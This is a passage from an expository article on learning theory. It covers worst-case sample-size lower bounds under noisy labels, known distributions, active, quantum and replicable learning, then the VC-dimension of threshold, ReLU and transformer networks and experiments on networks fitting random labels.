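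Suppose all the words are equally likely, u is uniform between 0 and 1, and each threshold z is drawn at random. If no training example lies between a threshold and a new email, the learner can't know on which side of the threshold the email falls. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's calculation, which Antos and Lugosi reuse, shows that any learner's average error is at least about 500/m − 500,000/m². An average error of 1% therefore requires at least about 49,000 examples. The earlier minimum of 18,394 came from a construction that works for every class with the same VC-dimension. The new minimum is about half of the 100,099 examples that are enough for a support vector machine.

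In this argument the distribution of emails is the same at every m, but the bad thresholds may change with m. Antos and Lugosi show that, for any learner, one fixed set of thresholds keeps the average error above (1 − η)500/m for infinitely many m, however small η is. They can go from an average over thresholds to one fixed set because the part of the error they count is never more than about four times its average.

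Without such a limit, the step can fail. Suppose each rule outputs 1 at exactly one whole number, and the adversary draws that number at random from a distribution with many rare values. The average error then falls only as a power of m, because the learner may not have seen the number if it is rare. But for any fixed number, a suitable learner's error falls exponentially in m.

Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022) showed in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves* that the VCL dimension replaces d in bounds of this kind. The VCL dimension is the largest k for which H has an infinite tree whose nodes are sets of k points, where H can label each set in all 2^k ways whatever the labels earlier on the path. It is never larger than the VC-dimension. If it equals k, then for every learner some fixed distribution keeps the average error above a constant times k/m for infinitely many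 m. Some learner also has an error on every distribution of at most a constant times k/m, plus a term that depends on the distribution and falls exponentially with m.

The rate also depends on the features. Word counts are whole numbers, and Bousquet and colleagues show that half-spaces on whole-number features have the exponential rate if all their weights are positive. If the weights can have both signs, the rate is 1/m again, because a rule such as "at least θ times as many mentions of 'prize' as of 'meeting'" is a threshold on fractions, and there is always another fraction between any two.

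### Fixed distributions with noisy labels

Noise changes the possible rates. Hanneke and Moran (2026) proved in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* that there are four, excluding the trivial case of a class with a single rule. The table compares them with the rates for clean labels.

| Class | Clean labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Any finite class with at least three rules | e^(−m) | e^(−m) |
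| Thresholds on the whole numbers | e^(−m) | almost e^(−m) |
| Thresholds on the real numbers | 1/m | faster than 1/√m, but by as little as the adversary likes |
| All rules on the whole numbers | arbitrarily slow | arbitrarily slow |

For a finite class, the worst-case rate of 1/√m can disappear because, under a fixed distribution, the gap g between the best risk L* and the risk of the next best rule stays constant as m grows. ERM fails to pick a best rule with probability at most 2N·e^(−g²m/2), where N is the number of rules. In the worst-case proofs, the adversary instead chooses distributions whose gap shrinks as m grows.

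For example, the hardest distribution for 289,000 noisy emails has a label bias of 0.044 and gives the voting rule an average excess risk of 1%. With ten times as many emails and the same bias, the excess risk falls to about 0.04%. If the adversary can instead lower the bias to suit the larger sample, the excess risk falls only to 0.32%.

ERM doesn't always achieve the best rate. According to *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (2025), its error falls exponentially only for finite classes. For infinite classes of finite VC-dimension, it guarantees only a rate somewhat faster than 1/√m. For thresholds on the whole numbers with noisy labels, ERM is therefore slower than another learner whose error falls almost exponentially.

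### When the learner knows the input distribution

Unlabelled emails are often free, and with enough of them a learner can estimate how often each kind occurs. In 1991 Gyora Benedek and Alon Itai studied learners that know the input distribution exactly. They showed that such a learner can learn H if and only if H has a finite cover for every error level above zero. A cover is a list of rules such that every rule in H differs from some rule on the list with probability at most that error level.

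If a list of N rules covers H to within ε/2, the learner can pick the listed rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. With clean labels this takes order ln(N/δ)/ε examples. Every learner needs at least about log₂ N′ examples, where N′ is the size of the smallest list that covers H to within 2ε, because each label supplies at most one bit. The size of the smallest cover depends on the distribution and can be small even when the VC-dimension is infinite. If only 20 different emails occur, no class has more than 2^20 rules that differ on them.

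The shattering proofs still apply to a learner that knows the distribution, because in them only the labels are unknown to the learner. Knowing the distribution therefore helps only when the distribution is easy. The learner can then stop earlier, whereas a learner without this knowledge needs enough examples for the worst case.

Knowing the input distribution may help only a little, even when the distribution is easy. Ben-David, Lu and Pál proved in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?* (2008) that for basic classes on the real line, knowing a smooth input distribution reduces the number of labelled examples needed by at most a constant factor, such as 2. They conjectured that something similar holds for every class and every distribution.

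For threshold rules with clean labels, knowing the distribution can roughly halve the number of examples a learner needs. A learner that doesn't know the distribution can use the smallest example labelled 1 as its threshold. Its error exceeds ε only if no example falls in the interval of probability ε just above the true threshold, so with ε = δ = 0.01 it needs 459 examples. A learner that knows the distribution can put its threshold in the middle, by probability, of the gap between the largest example labelled 0 and the smallest labelled 1. Its error exceeds ε with probability of about e^(−2εm), where m is the number of examples, so it needs about 230 for the same ε and δ.

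Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi (2013), however, found in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* that the saving from unlabeled data can be arbitrarily large for some classes of infinite VC-dimension.

With noisy labels, knowing the input distribution doesn't improve the worst-case rate. Devale, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Agnostic Marginal-Nonuniform Learning*, give the example of an email provider that has a large archive and will decide only later whether to detect spam, phishing or urgent messages. The emails are fixed, but the labels could follow any pattern and contain any amount of noise. The d-coin proof applies here because it uses the same d equally likely points at every sample size and changes only the label bias, so the worst-case excess risk still falls only as √(d/m). With clean labels, the adversary has to make the low-probability points rarer as m grows, so fixing the email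 distribution can help the learner.

The slow rate disappears if the learner is allowed an error slightly larger, in percentage terms, than the best rule's. Devale and colleagues prove that every class of finite VC-dimension has a rate of 1/m or better when the learner is compared with (1 + λ)L* instead of L*, where λ is a small positive number. The d-coin distribution is then no longer hard. For 289,000 emails, its best risk is about 47.8%, so with λ = 0.1 the filter may be wrong on up to 52.6% of emails. Every filter meets that target, because none is wrong on more than 52.2%.

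### When the learner chooses what to label

Labelling an email usually costs more than collecting one. Suppose the learner has a large pool of unlabelled emails and decides, one at a time, which of them a person should label. Researchers call this active learning.

For threshold rules with clean labels, the learner can collect the same 459 points as before, but unlabeled, and use binary search to find where the labels change from 0 to 1. This takes 9 labels instead of 459. At ε = 0.001 it takes 13 instead of 4,603, because the number of labels grows only as log(1/ε).

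The factor 1/ε in the clean-label bound comes from draws that land on the heavy point, and a learner that chooses which points get labeled can avoid them. On the heavy-point distribution, it requests the label of each of the 1,001 emails once and then makes no mistakes, however small ε is. The minimum of 962 labels from the proof with equally likely points still applies to this learner.

For half-spaces in two or more dimensions, the factor 1/ε can return for a different reason. Put 99 equally likely points on a circle, and let the true half-space output 1 at exactly one of them. Each label of 0 rules out only one candidate, and a rule that outputs 0 everywhere has error 1/99, just above 1%. The learner needs 98 labels to succeed with probability 99%. As ε shrinks and more points are placed on the circle, the number of labels needed grows as 1/ε.

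If the distribution stays fixed as the number of labels grows, a learner can eventually do better by choosing which points to label. Bousquet and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Steve Hanneke that for every class of finite VC-dimension, some active learner's error falls faster than 1/m on every realizable distribution, where m is the number of labels. Learners that receive random examples can't always do this, as thresholds on the real numbers show.

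Noise brings back much of the 1/ε² term. If all the probability is on one point, every label is a toss of the same coin, so having a choice is useless and the learner still needs 25,456 labels. In the construction with light points of bias α, each coin still takes about 1/α² tosses, but the learner spends none on the heavy point. The number of labels is then of order

d/α² = d(1 + L*/(2ε))².

The noise term is therefore of order dL*²/ε² rather than dL*/ε². Choosing which examples to label saves a factor of about 1/(2L*), which is large only if the best rule is accurate.

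The bit-counting proof gives minimums for both kinds of learner, because a label supplies the same information however the learner obtains it. The table shows these minimums for the spam filter with ε = 0.01.

| Best risk L* | Light points' share of the mail | Random examples needed | Chosen labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4,669 | 187 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 8,894 | 534 |
| 0.25 | 54% | 87,298 | 47,141 |
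| 0.48 | 100% | 161,929 | 161,929 |

In the last row there is no heavy point, and choosing the labels saves nothing.

### Quantum examples

A quantum example is a quantum state that combines all possible labelled examples, each with an amplitude equal to the square root of its probability. Measuring the state gives one ordinary random example, so a quantum learner can always do at least as well as an ordinary one. On some fixed distributions it needs far fewer examples. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of the features in some unknown subset are present, and all combinations of the n features are equally likely. An ordinary learner needs about n examples to identify the subset, while a quantum learner needs only a constant number.

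The basic step of the shattering proof fails for quantum examples. The label of a missed point has no effect on an ordinary sample, but every quantum example depends on the labels of all the points. This effect is small, however. If two labellings differ only on points with total probability p, the overlap of their quantum examples is 1 − p. For m examples the overlap is (1 − p)^m, which is also the probability that m ordinary examples miss all of those points.

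The best measurement for telling apart two equally likely quantum states with overlap F fails with probability ½(1 − √(1 − F²)). In the two-point problem for clean labels with ε = δ = 0.01, a learner therefore needs at least 161 quantum examples, compared with 390 ordinary ones. For the single noisy coin, the overlap per example is the affinity, √(1 − ε²), and the learner needs at least 32,288 quantum examples, compared with about 54,000 ordinary tosses.

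*Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* proves that in the worst case, quantum examples save at most a constant factor for any class, with clean or noisy labels. The proof restricts the labels of the shattered points to the codewords of an error-correcting code, which turns learning into identifying a quantum state. Any two codewords differ at many points, so a sufficiently accurate rule identifies the codeword exactly. The paper then calculates how often the best measurement picks the right state out of exponentially many.

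### When the learner must give the same answer twice

A stricter requirement on the learner raises the bound. Zhang studies replicable learners, which must make the same prediction at any given point when retrained with the same random seed, except with probability ρ. For these learners, the d term is of order d/(ρ²ε²) instead of d/ε².

The d-coin proof still works, but each coin now needs more tosses. Suppose a point appears n times in the sample, and consider biases ranging from clearly towards 0 to clearly towards 1. The learner's prediction has to change from 0 to 1 somewhere in between. No learner can estimate the bias from n tosses more precisely than about 1/√n, so for a fixed seed, the probability of predicting 1 rises gradually over a range of biases at least that wide. If the true bias lies in this range, two trainings with the same seed but different samples often disagree.

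The random seed can move the range so that any particular bias rarely falls inside it. But the prediction must be right for biases much larger than ε in either direction, so the range can move only within an interval about ε wide. Some bias therefore falls inside the range with probability at least about 1/(ε√n). To keep this probability at most ρ, the learner needs n to be at least about 1/(ρ²ε²) tosses for each of the d points.

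With ε = δ = 0.01, Zhang's lower bound for the spam filter is about 2.2 million examples when ρ = 0.05 and 55 million when ρ = 0.01. Without the replicability requirement, the best bound of the same form is 242,373 examples.

The learner that achieves the matching upper bound first trains about 1/ρ² filters by ERM on separate blocks of data, each of order d/ε² examples, and averages their predictions. Averages from two independent trainings typically differ by about ρ on any email. The learner must then turn these averages into a yes/no rule without losing accuracy or stability. An earlier learner by Hopkins, Impagliazzo and Ye had an additional term of order 1/(ρ²ε⁴) in its sample size, which Zhang removed for finite and countable domains.

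## What do the bounds say about neural networks?

A neural network combines many units, each about as simple as a half-space. If a network shatters a set of points, the lower bounds apply to it with the size of that set in place of d. Many networks shatter sets with at least as many points as the network has weights, and deep networks can shatter much larger sets.

### A shattered set for a two-layer network

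In the simplest kind of network, every unit is a threshold unit, which computes a half-space rule. A two-layer network of this kind has k hidden units that all receive the same n inputs, and one output unit that receives their k outputs. Each hidden unit has n weights and an offset, and the output unit has k weights and an offset, so the network has W = nk + 2k + 1 parameters.

Anthony and Bartlett prove that this network shatters at least nk + 1 points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1, if n is at least 3 and k is at most 2^(n+1)/(n² + n + 2). For n = 100, the condition allows up to about 2.5 × 10^26 hidden units. The result dates to Bartlett's 1993 paper, *Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension Bounds for Two- and Three-Layer Networks*.

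The points are corners of an n-dimensional cube. We choose k corners, any two of which differ in at least three positions. Each chosen corner has n neighbours, which differ from it in exactly one position. Two chosen corners cannot share a neighbour, because they would then differ in only two positions. The k corners therefore have nk different neighbours in total, and the network can label these neighbours in every possible way.

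Each hidden unit labels the neighbours of one chosen corner of the cube. Suppose the corner is the point with all coordinates 0. Its neighbours are e₁, …, eₙ, and they all lie on the plane x₁ + … + xₙ = 1, which cuts the corner off from the rest of the cube. Let the unit output 1 when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. If every weight is 1, all n neighbours lie on the unit's decision boundary. Raising wᵢ to 1.1 makes the unit output 1 at eᵢ, and lowering it to 0.9 makes the unit output 0. Each weight therefore sets the label of one neighbour by tilting the boundary slightly.

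The tilt doesn't affect the neighbours of other chosen corners. These neighbours have at least two coordinates equal to 1, so their sum is at least 1.8 and the unit outputs 1. The other hidden units work in the same way, with 0 and 1 exchanged wherever their own corner has a 1. The output unit outputs 1 only if all k hidden units do. At any neighbour, k − 1 of the hidden units output 1, so the remaining one determines the label.

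This network always labels the chosen corners 0. If we reverse every hidden unit and make the output unit output 1 when at least one hidden unit does, the network labels those corners 1 and can still give the neighbours every possible labelling. We can therefore add one chosen corner to the shattered set, which then has nk + 1 points.

With n = k = 100, the network has 10,201 parameters and shatters at least 10,001 points. At ε = δ = 0.01, the 1999 theorem for noisy labels then requires 312,532 examples on some distribution, and the 1989 theorem for clean labels requires 31,250. A single half-space on the same 100 inputs has a VC-dimension of only 101.

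### Storing many labels in one weight

In this construction each weight sets one label, and many researchers conjectured that the VC-dimension of a threshold network is at most proportional to its number of weights. *Neural Nets with Superlinear VC-Dimension* (Maass, 1994) disproved the conjecture. The important weights in Maass's networks are whole numbers from 1 to n, so each has about log₂ n binary digits, and a constant fraction of those digits can serve as labels. A network with at most 17n² weights then shatters n² log₂ n points. The points outnumber the weights only from n = 131,072, when the network has about 275 billion weights.

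No threshold network can exceed this by more than a constant factor. According to Anthony and Bartlett, the VC-dimension is less than 2W log₂(2u/ln 2), where u is the number of units, including the output unit. The VC-dimension of the network with 10,201 parameters is therefore between 10,001 and about 167,000.

Most modern networks instead use ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The VC-dimension of these networks depends on depth as well as the number of parameters. In *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017) proved that a ReLU network with W parameters and L layers has a VC-dimension of at most order WL log W, and that some such networks reach order WL log(W/L).

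The proof of the lower bound stores labels as the binary digits of weights. The shattered points are pairs (i, j), where i selects one of n weights between 0 and 1 and j selects one of its m binary digits. That digit is the pair's label. If the first three labels for some i are 1, 0 and 1, the weight is 0.101 in binary, or 0.625. The first layer picks out the weight, and later layers read its digits. The first digit of 0.625 is 1, because the number is at least ½. Removing that digit leaves 0.125, and doubling the result gives 0.25, whose first digit is 0. Doubling again gives 0.5, whose first digit is 1. Each step takes a few more layers, so a deeper network can read more labels from each weight.

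By their count, a network that reads ten digits one at a time has 53 layers and needs n + 322 parameters to shatter 10n points. With the same 10,201 parameters as the threshold network, it shatters 98,790 points, so the 1999 theorem requires 3,087,188 examples. Reading two digits at a time reduces the layers to 28 and adds only ten parameters. Bartlett and colleagues also obtained the logarithmic factor by reading several digits at once, and they proved that digit reading can't give a better bound.

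If each of the 10,201 parameters has only 32 bits, the network can't shatter more than 326,432 points, one for each bit, at any depth. If the parameters are exact real numbers, there may be no limit. Anthony and Bartlett give a smooth, steadily increasing activation function, almost indistinguishable from the standard sigmoid, for which a network with one input and two hidden units has infinite VC-dimension.

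### Transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of T tokens (words or pieces of words). Their attention layers let each position use information from other positions. In hard attention, a position takes information only from the position with the highest score, whereas in softmax attention, which practical models use, it takes a weighted average over all positions.

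For hard attention, *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (Yang, Srebro and Li, 2026) proves an upper bound of order WL log(TW) on the VC-dimension and a lower bound of order WL log(TW/L). The shattered set uses the input sequence as a lookup table. With 1,025 positions, 1,024 of them can hold all the possible patterns of ten labels, one per position. A stored address from 0 to 1,023 picks one pattern and so fixes ten labels. With 12 layers, one stored number can hold 12 addresses, one for each layer's lookup, and so fix 120 labels. Lengthening the input from about a thousand tokens to about a million only doubles the labels per lookup, from 10 to 20.

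Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, a practice called chain of thought. Training examples that include these steps contain far more text than a single label. Yang and colleagues show that in the worst case the learner still needs order WL log((T + T′)W/L)/ε clean examples, where T′ is the number of tokens written. In their hard case, the intermediate text depends on the input but not on the unknown labels, so the learner gets one answer from each example and no information about the answers to other inputs, as in the shattering proofs for a single label.

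For softmax attention, the known bounds are much further apart. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the VC-dimension of a fixed-size transformer with real-valued weights is at most of order n⁴, where n is the input length, and can be at least of order n. The lower bound uses a transformer that, given a suitable encoding of the positions, can compute any rule that depends only on the number of 1s in a binary string of length n. This transformer shatters n + 1 strings, one for each possible number of 1s.

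Their upper bound also implies that a transformer of fixed size can't compute every rule that depends only on how many times each symbol appears. With six symbols instead of two, the number of ways to divide n positions among the symbols grows as n⁵, so these rules have a VC-dimension of order n⁵, which exceeds the upper bound for long inputs.

| Network | VC-dimension can be at least of order | Always at most of order |
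|---|---|---|
| Threshold units | W log W | W log W |
| ReLU units, L layers | WL log(W/L) | WL log W |
| Transformer, hard attention, T tokens | WL log(TW/L) | WL log(TW) |
| Transformer of fixed size, softmax attention, n tokens | n | n⁴ |

### Networks that fit random labels

Trained networks often predict well from far fewer examples than these bounds require. In the best-known experiments on this, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016) trained standard image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, and then trained them again after replacing every label with a random one.

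One of the networks, a small version of a design called Inception, had 1,649,402 parameters, or 33 for each training image. Trained without any of the usual techniques against overfitting, it matched every training label, whether the labels were true or random. Its accuracy on new images was 85.75% after training on the true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, close to the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of about a million random labels.

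The random-label runs closely resemble the lower-bound proofs, which also use random labels, and they suggest that the VC-dimension is large. If a yes/no version of the network can fit more than half of all labellings of the 50,000 images, then it shatters at least 25,000 of them, by the counting lemma behind the bound (em/d)^d. The bound 0.125√(d/m) then implies that every learner with 50,000 examples has an average excess risk of at least 8.8 percentage points on some distribution.

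The upper bounds are less useful than the lower bounds here. The two runs use the same network, training method and number of images, so a guarantee that depends only on d and m must allow the same gap between training and test error in both. The gap is 90 percentage points with random labels, so no valid guarantee of this kind can explain the much smaller gap with true labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why we can't resolve the puzzle by assuming that the training method effectively searches only a small, simple part of the class. If it did, it would have failed to fit the random labels, and the training error would have been high. This argument might not apply if the part searched depends on the labels, but that part's complexity would then depend on the data and not only on the network.

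Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 copies of a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with the same random labels but different starting weights. By the end of training, the copies agreed almost perfectly on the training images. On new images they grew more confident and disagreed more, and their accuracy stayed near chance. The predicted label of a new image was spread evenly over the classes across different starting weights, so the starting weights served as the learner's coin toss. With true labels, the copies disagreed little on training or new images.

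In a further 240 runs, Attri and Guth varied the network's width and the number of training images, which ranged from 3,125 to 50,000. With a fixed batch size and learning rate, the width needed to fit random labels grew roughly as the number of images to the power 0.4. The number of weights grows about as the square of the width, so the number of weights needed grew almost in proportion to the number of labels. This estimate is rough because each setting had a single run.

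Language models also memorize an amount roughly proportional to their number of parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained GPT-style transformers on random strings, where the only thing to learn is the strings themselves. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so ordinary training doesn't pack data into the digits of the weights as the deep ReLU construction does. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.785 bits per parameter for another family of small transformers tested on random labels.

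These capacities come from training, so they don't measure the VC-dimension, which depends on every setting of the weights, whether or not training can find it. They show that a model can have both the ability to memorize and the ability to predict. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorized passages until their capacity was full, and then memorization fell as the models learned general patterns.

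Models can also memorize wrong labels and still generalize. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained language models on tasks such as addition with some wrong answers mixed in, for example 3012 + 2473 = 7143. The models first predicted the correct sum, 5485, even for the mislabeled examples. Later they memorized the wrong answers but still reached near-perfect accuracy on new problems. The wrong labels did not prevent generalization because the correct rule was simple and most examples followed it, whereas in the d-coin distribution every point has its own independent direction.

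### Bounds based on the size of the weights

Another kind of bound limits the size of the weights instead of their number, and requires the outputs for the two labels to be separated by a margin. A set of points is shattered with margin γ if, for some number s, the rules can produce every labelling with outputs of at least s + γ at points labelled 1 and at most s − γ at points labelled 0. The size of the largest such set is the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which replaces the VC dimension d in the bound.

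Suppose linear rules with no offset act on n features, with inputs of length at most 1 and weight vectors of length at most B. The length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The output at each of the points e₁, e₂ and so on is the corresponding weight, so with s = 0 a margin of γ = 0.1 requires weights of at least 0.1 in size. A vector of 100 weights of ±0.1 has length exactly 1, so if B = 1 the rules shatter 100 of these points with margin 0.1, but not 101, even if there are 1,000 features. In general, the fat-shattering dimension is of the order of the smaller of n and (B/γ)². At a margin of 0.01, (B/γ)² is 10,000, so the 1,000 features set the limit again.

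For networks, the result depends on how one measures the weights. *The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) compares two measures of the hidden-layer weight matrix. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and is never smaller than the spectral norm.

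They proved that limiting the spectral norm isn't enough for ReLU networks. If the number of inputs is large enough, the fat-shattering dimension is at least of order

(b·B·R)² × width / γ²,

where b limits the length of the output weights, B the spectral norm and R the length of the inputs, and the width is the number of hidden units. (The bound holds once this quantity is large enough compared with B² and the width.) Since fat-shattering dimension gives a lower bound on sample size in this setting, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows in proportion to the width, even though the spectral norm stays the same. Limiting the Frobenius norm removes the dependence on width altogether.

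An example from the paper shows why width matters. A 100 × 100 matrix with random entries of +0.1 and −0.1 has a spectral norm below a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the matrix, because the signs mostly cancel. Taking absolute values, which a pair of ReLU units can do, turns every entry into 0.1 and raises the spectral norm to 10. The Frobenius norm is 10 before and after. Sufficiently smooth activation functions can't increase the spectral norm to the same extent, and Vardi and colleagues show that for them the spectral norm is enough.

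Small weights may therefore explain why some large networks need few examples, but the evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained networks on random labels using weight decay, which penalizes large weights. It stopped AlexNet from fitting the labels, but Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted them perfectly. They also thought the norm-based bounds available at the time did not seem to explain their results. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) adds more generally that such a bound may be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data exactly.

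### Reading the bound for a given network

The figure of 312,532 examples for the 10,201-parameter network limits what anyone can guarantee without assumptions about the distribution, but it doesn't predict how many examples the network will need on a particular task. The bound relies on a hard distribution in which a biased coin flip decides the label at each of 10,001 corners of a cube, and photographs or emails needn't resemble that. A particular task also has one fixed distribution, which can be easier to learn than the worst case.

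If the labels are clean and the true rule is a single half-space on the 100 inputs, a support vector machine needs at most 10,099 examples for an average error of 1%. The corresponding minimum for the whole network class is about 183,940, because the training set must be large enough for every rule that the network can compute.

The bound also doesn't rank networks by how accurate they will be on new data. Zhang and colleagues trained a fully connected network with 1,735,178 parameters and an Inception network with slightly fewer. Both fitted the CIFAR-10 training images perfectly, whether the labels were true or random. After training on the true labels, the fully connected network was 52.39% accurate on new images and Inception was 85.75% accurate. Inception did better because its structure suits images better, which neither the number of parameters nor the size of a shattered set measures.

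Testing a trained network takes far fewer examples than guaranteeing in advance that training will succeed. By Hoeffding's inequality, 26,492 fresh labelled examples are enough to measure the network's error to within one percentage point with 99% confidence, whatever its VC-dimension.
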